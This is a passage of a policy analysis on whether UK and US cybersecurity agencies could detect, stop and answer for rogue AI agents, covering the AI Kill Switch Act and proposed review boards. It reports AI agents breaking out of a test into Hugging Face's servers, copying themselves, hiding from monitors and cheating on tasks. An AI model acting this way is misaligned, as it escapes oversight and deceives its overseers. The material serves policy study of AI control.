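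Ministers would have the power to make the regulations, and how much the NCSC would have to do depends on what they contain. The NCSC already receives technical reports about incidents, so it might receive reports about near misses as well, but inspecting a developer or imposing sanctions would normally be a regulator's job. If the NCSC helped to inspect companies, they might be less willing to confide in it.

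Even a broad version of the clause would leave gaps. If an agent broke into a British counterpart of Australia's Medicare portal, the bill might not apply, because it leaves out most of the public sector. It also excludes retailers and local councils, though several MPs have tried to include some of them. A developer with no important British customers might also fall outside it. And the power to inspect a developer would come too late to stop an agent that already had its own copy of the weights. Testing might show that a model was prone to copying itself, which would be a good reason to use the power before an incident.

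In October peers defeated the government twice on the bill, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity. Neither vote concerned AI. On 16 November a Lords committee complained that the bill's scope was limited. Alexander Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that a major vote on the bill was eight days away. MPs rejected a similar register in June by 258 votes to 151, and the two Houses must settle their differences before the bill can become law. Even then, the AI clause will have little effect until ministers have consulted industry and written the regulations. If a rogue agent appeared this winter, the NCSC would have the same powers as it had last summer.

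### The NCSC and the five duties

The table scores the NCSC's current authority on the scale used for CISA, from 0 (no real way to carry out the duty) to 2 (able to act on its own authority wherever the agent is).

| Duty | Developer-hosted | Rented | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the agent | 0: the evidence is in the developer's logs | 0: the account looks like any other | 1: the NCSC can warn organisations that use its services |
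| Receive reports | 1: voluntary | 1: voluntary | 1: compulsory only for some essential and digital services, through their regulators |
| Decide what to do | 0: the developer decides | 0: the cloud provider decides | 0: each owner decides, even in government |
| Stop the agent | 1: the NCSC can ask the developer | 1: it can ask the provider | 1: it can advise owners; GCHQ could act with a warrant |
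| Answer for the result | 0: no agency has this job | 0: no agency has this job | 1: the NCSC answers for its help to victims, and the NCA for finding culprits |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

CISA scored one point higher than the NCSC on hijacked machines because it can tell federal agencies what to do. The two scored the same on everything else. If the practice in Leeds had never signed up for the NCSC's warnings, the NCSC's detection score would fall to 0 and its total to 3, which is also CISA's total when an agent avoids federal computers.

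A rented server in Britain may be easier to deal with than its score suggests. Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to an official estimate that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, quoted in June. The NCSC could therefore reach most of the market by contacting two companies. But an agent could still rent from a smaller company abroad, and the NCSC would first have to know about the agent.

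Sobel's clause would have raised the score for stopping an agent, but by giving powers to a Secretary of State rather than the NCSC. The government's clause could raise the score for receiving reports about developer-hosted agents from 1 to 2, if the regulations required developers to report directly to the NCSC. The October incident response plan could matter more than either clause, because it could name the body that decides what to do, and may not need an Act of Parliament to do so.

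If that body were the NCSC, it would be harder to hold accountable for the result than CISA is. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. The Foreign Secretary answers to Parliament for GCHQ, and a committee of MPs and peers oversees much of its work in private. The Australian government released its emails to parliament, which is how the public learned how long OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach had gone unread. If the warning had gone to an NCSC inbox, the public might never have found out.

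## What would the bills before Congress change?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House, would let the federal government order a company to shut down a rogue agent, which CISA can now only request. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give CISA most of the work, whereas the shutdown clause that MPs debated in Britain did not mention the NCSC. Several other bills would create boards to investigate incidents afterwards.

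### Who would hold the power?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would add a section to the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA. It assigns nearly every task to the Secretary of Homeland Security, "acting through the Director" of CISA. This wording usually means that the Secretary holds the power and the agency does the work. CISA would write the rules, judge whether an incident had occurred, check that companies complied, and consider their appeals.

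Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, working through CISA's director and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Because the Secretary issues the order, a CISA director could not shut down a model alone, and the Secretary could decline to act on CISA's findings.

The bill covers only large companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. To be covered, a company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

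A system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. In May, the Palisade researchers put the rent for an Nvidia H100 chip at $2.50 to $4 an hour. At those rates, $100 million buys 25 to 40 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about three and a half to five and a half months. Because the test uses the market price, a system could be covered even if its developer owned the chips and spent less than $100 million.

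CISA would have to update the definitions of both the company and the system within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that CISA would also decide which incidents are covered. The bill's text doesn't expressly give it that power, which matters a great deal for the Hugging Face case.

### What would companies have to do?

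CISA's rules would require each company to report incidents and to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

| Event that starts the clock | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law | CISA issues binding rules | 90 days, then yearly |
| The bill becomes law | CISA publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days |
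| A company learns of a covered incident | The company reports it to the Secretary | 15 days |
| The Secretary issues an emergency order | The company obeys, keeps the model weights and activity records, and tells users | As soon as practicable |
| The Secretary issues an emergency order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours |
| The company asks for reconsideration | The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal | 5 days |
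| The Secretary issues an emergency order | The company may go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 60 days |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. This makes sense if an agent is breaking into hospitals, but a company that received a mistaken order could lose several days' business before anyone reviewed it. CISA would also review its own judgement. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on every order, but the bill sets no deadline for these reports.

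Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as the CIRCIA rule will give critical infrastructure companies. Even that deadline would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require companies to tell victims, so American officials would have had to pass on the warning.

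A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with covered revenue of exactly $500 million would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days. The department would have to hold a hearing first and would consider whether the company had acted in good faith and admitted the violation. It would also gain the power to subpoena documents and testimony, which CISA now has in only one narrow situation. Companies' submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

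Lieu's description of the emergency power is milder than the bill's text. Lieu (2026), *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, promises a graduated response that would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill requires every order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but it tells CISA only to consider requiring a graduated system, with steps such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A Secretary who thought a shutdown proportionate would not have to try anything else first.

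### What counts as losing control?

Four kinds of event would trigger the duty to report and the power to give orders:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
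4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The fourth covers any case in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not harm follows. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An agent would probably qualify if it switched off a server's security updates to keep the server running, or if an attacker had hijacked it. The bill would therefore cover some agents that CISA's current definition of an incident misses because they misbehave without breaking into anything.

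The word "goal" is ambiguous, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which was the goal OpenAI had set. A company's lawyers could argue that the agents pursued an intended goal by unintended means. The government could answer that breaking into another company was itself a goal that nobody intended. The bill's examples support the government's reading, because most of them describe what a system does and would make little sense if only its final purpose counted.

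### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the breach and says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" it. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation, so the bill may not cover it.

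On a narrow reading of the bill, OpenAI would have had nothing to report and the Secretary nothing to order, because ExploitGym was a structured test and the agents were still working on it when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. On a wider reading, the test covered only what happened inside the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment, and its staff had not agreed to be part of a test.

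The narrow reading fits the text better. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, "other structured testing" could well include tests in uncontrolled environments. The wider reading fits what the sponsors said they wanted, but a court would start with the text.

The dates may explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face announced it. Whoever wrote the exclusion almost certainly did not have the breach in mind, and was probably trying to avoid punishing companies for looking for dangerous behaviour. That aim is sensible, because companies would have a reason to test less if every alarming test result could bring a government order. Congress could keep the protection and close the gap by adding that the exclusion ends when a system reaches a computer outside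 the test. CISA probably could not make this change itself, because its power to update definitions does not cover the definition of an incident.

Some of these events might still have counted as covered incidents. The trouble on the package server that an OpenAI team noticed in May began in a training run, which is not obviously a test. If it was a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government in June, weeks before the main attack. Requiring that report is perhaps the most useful thing the bill could have done, but the requirement would have applied only if the bill covered the models at all.

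### Would it cover a model that nobody can buy?

As interpreted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply only to systems that companies offer to others. That would exclude the research prototype that did most of the damage, which had no customers and no revenue.

The bill's wording allows another interpretation, because it applies the revenue test to the company and the computing test to the system. Once a company qualifies because of one product, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean any of its systems that meets the computing test. OpenAI would then qualify because of its commercial models, and the requirement would also cover the prototype if its development had used $100 million of computing.

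But the company must have earned the $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, the bill would exempt most new models in the year they came out, not just prototypes, and developers often replace models within a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol after it, so neither could have earned anything in 2025. Congress can hardly have meant to exempt the newest systems and cover the old ones, which is a good argument for interpreting "such technology" more broadly.

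CISA could remove the doubt in its first set of rules, since it can rewrite both definitions and must consider a system's capabilities and how companies deploy it. The testing exclusion would still cover an unreleased model while its developer was evaluating it, but not one the developer had put to work inside the company, for example writing code, because that is ordinary use.

### Could anyone shut down a copy?

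Suppose an agent steals its own weights and installs itself on the haulage firm's server in Ohio. If the model is a covered system, gaining unauthorised access to the weights counts as a loss-of-control scenario, and the developer must report it within 15 days of finding out. The report would give CISA information it might never get today, but a 15-day deadline is slow for an agent that can copy itself. If each copy made a new one every two days on average and nobody removed any, one copy would become about 1,800 in that time (e^(0.5 × 15) ≈ 1,808).

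The Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down, but the developer cannot reach the haulage firm's machine. Read strictly, the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" would apply wherever the model was running. No developer can meet that standard today once a model's weights have escaped. A strict reading would also stop large companies from publishing the weights of their best models. A looser reading, which limits the duty to machines the company controls, is more plausible because the bill refers to a company's own technology and requires the company to obey orders only as soon as practicable.

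On either reading, the order goes to the wrong party. The haulage firm isn't a covered company because it does not sell access to an AI system, and unknowingly renting a server to a copy would not make most cloud providers covered companies either. The Secretary could not order them to do anything. If the agent had installed an open-weight model instead, as many agents did in the Palisade experiments, the developer of the original model would have even less to do with the copy.

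Lieu seems to be focused on models that developers host themselves. In August he argued that Congress must act this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill would make a large difference for those models. If it covered the company and the incident, CISA's score for developer-hosted agents would rise from 2 to 7 out of 10, on the scale used for its present authority. Receiving reports, deciding what to do and stopping the agent would each rise to 2, and answering for the result would rise to 1 because of the reports to Congress. The scores for agents on rented and hijacked machines would stay at 2 and 5. The score for developer-hosted agents that escape during a test would also stay the same, if the narrow reading is correct.

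### Boards to investigate afterwards

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different sort of body in September, a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would review attacks by AI agents after they happen, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is set up the same way. Like the NTSB, Markey's board would not assign legal fault, and it would stay separate from regulators' enforcement work.

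The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. That would make outsiders less dependent on developers, who now decide how much access to give an organisation such as METR, for how long and on what terms. Markey complained that the public was learning critical details "piecemeal" from companies with little reason to disclose their failures. Since the board would not assign blame, companies might speak to it more freely than to a prosecutor, although their lawyers would still worry about how victims might use a published report.

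The board would examine attacks by agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine narrowly averted attacks, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. The Hugging Face breach would qualify if a company that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure. The Medicare breach affected a foreign government's system, so it would probably fall outside the board's main remit even though an American company ran the agent. An agent's breach of an American health portal would clearly qualify. Johnson describes the bill as a response to models that escape their sandboxes, cases that Lieu and Moran's exclusion may miss.

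Markey's board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, so CISA would have no special role. CISA could supply evidence from victims, but the board could examine CISA's performance as part of its work on gaps in oversight. This separation is reasonable because an agency that had issued or recommended a shutdown order should not be the only one to judge whether the order was right.

In November, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties backed a second proposal, which would create a board to review cybersecurity and AI together (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

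The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, with CISA managing and funding it. Its members came from government and industry, and its best-known report criticised Microsoft over Chinese hackers' theft of American officials' emails. It could not subpoena anyone. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. If Congress created a board by law, a department could not abolish it so easily. Subpoena power and a budget that did not depend on CISA would also make the new board stronger.

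Senator Mark Warner of Virginia put forward a third version in July. His bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Secretary of Commerce within 90 days of enactment (U.S. Senate, 2026). CISA would not run the board, but its director would choose at least one member, as would the Secretary and the head of NIST, the standards institute.

None of these boards could stop an agent while it was running. They might also take a long time to start work, because Markey's board would need five Senate confirmations and CISA is still waiting for one.

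### Objections to a kill switch

Luke O'Grady (2026) thinks that the Kill Switch Act would make AI less secure. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece for CyberScoop, he calls the switch a back door and compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in the chip. O'Grady fears that attackers would target the switch too, at a time when banks, power grids and water systems are coming to depend on AI agents. Foreign governments might also avoid American models that the US government could turn off.

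The kill switch is less like the Clipper Chip than it seems. Developers that host their own models can already turn them off, as OpenAI did in July. The bill would require them to keep that ability, but would not let the government turn models off remotely. O'Grady himself notes that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens only the availability of a service. A shutdown could still harm customers who depend on a model, and someone might cause one by forging an order or taking over a company's controls. CISA would have to consider that risk in its rules, and could require companies to have a backup ready.

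His complaint that the bill leaves CISA too much discretion is harder to answer. The bill defines a loss of control so broadly that the Secretary can act when hardly any harm has occurred. A company could lose its main product for days because an AI agent disobeyed in some minor way, or because a Secretary disliked the company. Courts could eventually correct this. Requiring serious harm, or a credible risk of it, would remove most of the danger with little downside.

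O'Grady also considers revenue and computing power poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. He is right, since smaller open models have already copied themselves in experiments. Revenue better indicates which companies can afford to comply. As computing gets cheaper, developers will be able to train equally capable systems for less than $100 million, so CISA would need to use its yearly updates well. O'Grady would prefer compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability.

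Republicans made another objection at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before writing new ones, and pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology, wanted regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive. He argued that the Hugging Face incident resulted from human decisions, since people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. The law can require them to take reasonable care.

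Chilson is largely right about the incidents of 2026, all of which had an operator. But the main hacking law is hard to apply when nobody asked an agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing that law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacking. The two Democratic-leaning replies at the hearing focused on prevention. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies could not excuse gaps in their own systems by calling their models too strong to control. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs the Kill Switch Act, wanted companies to test models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access.

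Lieu cites the events of June 2026 to answer the claim that the government already has enough power. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. This is fairly good evidence that the government can force a commercial model offline without a new law. It also supports Lieu's point that a trade rule is a clumsy tool, with no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Export controls would be less useful against an unreleased model run only by its developer's American staff.

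Burlison also doubted that a regulation would still make sense after the two or three years it took to write. CISA's record supports him. Its CIRCIA rule is already more than a year late, so 90 days for the kill switch rules looks very optimistic. The Secretary could probably issue an emergency order soon after enactment, because the bill itself defines the companies and incidents it covers and does not make orders depend on the rules. But the duties to maintain a shutdown capability and report incidents would come only with CISA's rules.

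### What happens in January?

By late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July. Markey's bill, Warner's bill and the bipartisan proposal for a review board had not become law either. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their leaders on the homeland security committees were already planning their agendas, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so the bill may be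 more likely to get a hearing next year. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

The Kill Switch Act will also have to compete with broader bills. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, as Lieu wants, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for it by late November. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined that month, would make companies publish and follow safety plans. Either bill could include the Kill Switch Act's duty to report incidents, which would leave the shutdown power as the main provision found only in Lieu and Moran's bill.

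## Should a cybersecurity agency lead, or only respond?

Neither CISA nor the NCSC is the lead agency for rogue AI agents, and even the Kill Switch Act would leave the final say with the Secretary of Homeland Security. Officials and researchers have proposed three arrangements. A cybersecurity agency could lead the response from the first call to the final report. The agency could instead handle only the emergency, while a body that understands AI models investigates the cause and makes the main decisions. Or whoever ran the agent could be responsible for it, with agencies only helping.

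### A cybersecurity agency in charge

The case for a cybersecurity agency is mostly practical. The first sign of a rogue agent will probably be a strange login or a missing file, and the victim will need someone to call at any hour. CISA and the NCSC routinely take such calls. They know the security staff at the large cloud companies, write joint advice with their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and have experience with emergencies, such as SolarWinds, in which nobody yet knows how far an intruder has got. A new body would need years to build the same contacts.

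Jen Easterly, who ran CISA from 2021 to 2025, makes part of this case in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Under her, CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where technology companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators share information about threats and plan defences with officials. She found that fierce competitors would cooperate on security if the government gave them a good reason to meet.

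Yet she does not want CISA to be in charge. She wants a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI developers and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation. Their assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She thinks this needs no new agency or law. Such a council might well have noticed that the break-ins at Hugging Face and at an Australian health portal were connected. But it would be too slow to stop an agent, so someone else, presumably CISA, would still have to handle the first hours of an incident.

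Others who want CISA to do more also stop short of putting it in charge. Senators Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Mike Rounds (Republican) wrote in November to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the senators want CISA to speed up the use of defensive AI tools by banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies. They expect the task force to set security standards for agents. A 2025 paper described in R Street Institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing ‘agentic’ AI deployment risks* suggests that CISA could help companies warn one another about agents' unintended behaviour and publish tools for testing agents. Lieu and Moran, the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, want a larger role for CISA than almost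 anyone else does.

CISA's reduced capacity is probably part of the reason. Former officials and industry leaders told Axios they feared the agency could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for AI-assisted attacks, a more familiar problem than rogue agents. Congress could fix this with money and staff, so CISA's current limits are a weak argument against ever letting a cybersecurity agency lead.

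### Model specialists in charge

The idea that AI specialists should handle AI emergencies predates the escapes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed a government response unit and a hotline staffed by people who know AI, and loss of control was one of the three dangers it examined. It drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also have to prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or what form they will take.

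The Hugging Face breach gave this view an example. In *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treat the breach as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its objective in ways nobody intended. They want the law to require companies to report such incidents, including those involving unreleased models. They would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which removes legal obstacles to sharing information about cyber threats, to cover misalignment.

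They look for expertise to the AI centre at NIST, known in July as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives about $10 million a year, which CISA spends in less than two days. Britain's AISI has about $88 million. The think tanks that have studied CAISI's budget recommend $59 million to $100 million. At present, CAISI could advise on one serious incident but would probably struggle with two.

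Britain has the money and the specialists, but its arrangements are new. The government broke up its technology ministry in July. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported seven weeks later that some of the ministry's functions had not been permanently reassigned. The Cabinet Office now sets the overall AI strategy, and the business department keeps part of AI policy. AISI belongs to a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former science minister, which reports to the prime minister and is modelled on the country's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*.

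This brings the specialists close to the person who would make the hardest decisions, but it doesn't give anyone more power. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). A year later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to an incident like the one involving Hugging Face and whether he thought them adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

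Model specialists would also depend on the companies they were judging. RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a fictional government-funded model called FlowGPT. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials could not judge the model's risks themselves and relied on the developer's assessment. They had no specialist body to consult, so the exercises may show the need for one as much as its limits.

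### The operator in charge

Martin, the former head of the NCSC, starts from the principle that every agent has an owner, the person or organisation that set it going, who must answer for what it does. He bases this on Jack Watling's comparison with military command. Armies limit what soldiers may do on impulse, because one bad decision can ruin a mission, and they hold commanders responsible for their subordinates, whether people or robots.

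Martin wants this to be the starting point for codes, rules and eventually laws on AI agents. He doesn't specify what agencies would still do, but if operators must contain their agents and pay for the damage, agencies would mostly help victims and trace operators who stay silent.

The principle would mainly help prevent break-ins, since an operator who expects to pay for one has a reason to watch the agent. The Just Security essay shows what that might involve, in safeguards meant for companies that the American government may authorise, under a presidential memorandum of August 2026, to attack foreign cybercriminals' computers. If those companies use agents, the essay recommends that they test the agents on realistic simulated networks, monitor them live, be able to shut them down and keep logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends stronger penalties for reckless companies. A small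 business that sells translations, unlike a defence contractor, could not do all this itself and would have to rely on whoever sold it the agent.

WannaCry and NotPetya, the precedents Martin cites, support the principle for assigning blame but not for handling emergencies. The White House did not publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry until December 2017, seven months after the worm appeared. A researcher had stopped most of its spread on the first day by registering a domain name he found in its code. British hospitals had to repair their systems without help from the worm's owner.

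Assigning blame also requires identifying who operates the agent. Several American banks say they cannot tell whether an agent that gets into a customer's account is rogue or is fetching data for the customer, according to Greig and Smalley. Asha Hemrajani and Ian Monteiro, in RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), want organisations to control and trace the digital identities their agents use, which would make operators easier to find. They also want boards, security chiefs and regulators to share accountability. That may work inside a large company, but it would work poorly for outsiders, because a victim needs one party to call and those who share responsibility can blame each other.

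Some cases are still hard. According to R Street Institute's summary, the paper points to hijacked models and to trouble between several companies' agents, for which nobody clearly owns the risk. Martin expects the principle to be "fiendishly difficult" to apply, but in August he thought there was time because few people could yet use such capable agents. By the end of November, CISA had responded to numerous intrusions by criminals using AI agents, so there is less time than he thought.

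### What RAND found missing

In a RAND report on emergencies rather than blame, Somani and colleagues looked for gaps at three points in the response to a loss of control.

| Stage | What is missing | What they want done, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agreement on which abilities are dangerous and which signs to watch for; outside checks on developers' tests | Governments and developers agree on a definition and criteria; governments share information and track computing power; developers and researchers improve the tests |
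| Escalation | A threshold for declaring an emergency | Developers write escalation plans and rehearse them; governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who speak up |
| Containment | Reliable ways to hold a system once it has gained resources | Developers prepare fast and flexible measures and fund research with others; governments help to protect model weights |

Nobody is in charge of all this. Of the 12 recommendations in the report's summary, eight are addressed at least partly to developers, seven to governments and two to AI safety institutes such as AISI. None mentions a cybersecurity agency or calls for governments to choose a lead body. The RAND researchers come closest to making companies responsible, though without Martin's emphasis on liability.

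Relying on developers makes sense when an agent runs on the developer's own servers. Gruetzemacher argues that, without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile system before it does widespread damage. Neither argument helps much with an agent that runs a published model on a rented server, because the developer cannot shut it down.

The missing threshold may be the easiest gap to fill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale that runs up to level 5. At level 2, the signs are sporadic or come mainly from research. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in real use, as well as strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale would help officials judge how worried to be about AI in general, but it is less useful to someone who has found one suspicious server and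 must decide whether to alert the minister urgently.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model, setting out their claims about why it is safe. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have at most 24 hours to tell a government agency, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act, and the agency could then coordinate containment. The alarm that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June might have reached the government by 28 June under this rule, if the company had claimed that it could keep the model inside a test.

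A threshold also reduces argument about how serious an incident is. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues saw officials debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding to it.

### Would a security agency ask why?

The most serious worry about letting a cybersecurity agency lead is that it may treat a misaligned model as an ordinary security lapse. Its staff look for attackers and the weaknesses they use. If a company's model broke into a system to get the answers to a test, their record might accurately list a leaked password, an outdated server and an intruder that has now gone, but omit that the intruder was the model and why it broke in.

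CISA's own vocabulary gives some grounds for this. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop in May, quotes the definition of an AI incident from a handbook by CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The definition covers events that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information on any of them, so the AI system is the victim. The Hugging Face break-in hardly fits, because the servers in danger belonged to another company and did not depend on OpenAI's models. Raunak and Cihon proposed a second category for harm that an AI system causes, which includes reward hacking, and planned separate guidance for it. In October CISA joined NIST and the NSA in describing "control incidents", so it has accepted the distinction, at least in voluntary advice.

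If responders fix a weakness without addressing why the agents exploited it, the agents can get out again. In early July, OpenAI's investigators secured the package server without understanding what the agents were trying to do, and the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests restarted.

The same motive can also appear without a break-in. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six of the leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. AISI found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. An agency that collects only reports of intrusions would miss nearly all of this cheating, which is the best warning of which models are likely to intrude next.

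Model specialists could make the opposite mistake. If they recorded the Hugging Face incident purely as misalignment, they might overlook the human failures: the exposed passwords, the ignored alarm and the decision to restart. An incident form could avoid both errors if it included questions about how the agent got in, what task it was pursuing and for whom. CISA can easily add the questions about the task, but it will usually need the developer or a specialist body to answer them.

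Defenders of the cybersecurity agencies can reply that containment need not wait until someone knows who is responsible. Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its servers before it knew whose they were. The players in the Los Angeles exercise described by Smith and colleagues also had a list of steps to take whoever was responsible, including plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. This is a good reply for the first hours of most incidents, because suspending a suspicious server does little harm and its owner can turn it back on if the suspicion was wrong.

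That reply is weaker when containment itself does serious harm. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes. The mildest isolate particular systems, the middle class includes shutting down networks and denying an AI system computing power, and the most severe include cutting off electricity and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. No government could sensibly black out a region without a good idea of what it was fighting. Diagnosis also matters when the best response to one culprit rules out the best response to another, as the players found when they could not tell a rogue agent from a Chinese attack.

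Somebody must also decide when the emergency is over. Deleting the copies on known machines may be enough if a person launched the agent and is now in custody. If the behaviour comes from a model that thousands of people use, it could start again elsewhere the same day. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise therefore wanted to capture a copy of the model and study it quickly. Many of them doubted that the government could do this without AI companies, which employ most of the experts.

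### One agent in three countries

Suppose the haulage firm in Ohio notices somebody trying stolen passwords on its systems. The traffic comes from three rented servers, in Virginia, London and Frankfurt, each with a different cloud company. The accounts are in a false name and the customer pays in cryptocurrency. Each server is running an agent on an open-weight model, and nobody knows who launched it.

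The table shows how the response might go if a cybersecurity agency led, if model specialists led, or if the law relied on the operator.

| Time since the firm noticed | Question | Cybersecurity agency leads | Model specialists lead | Operator answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
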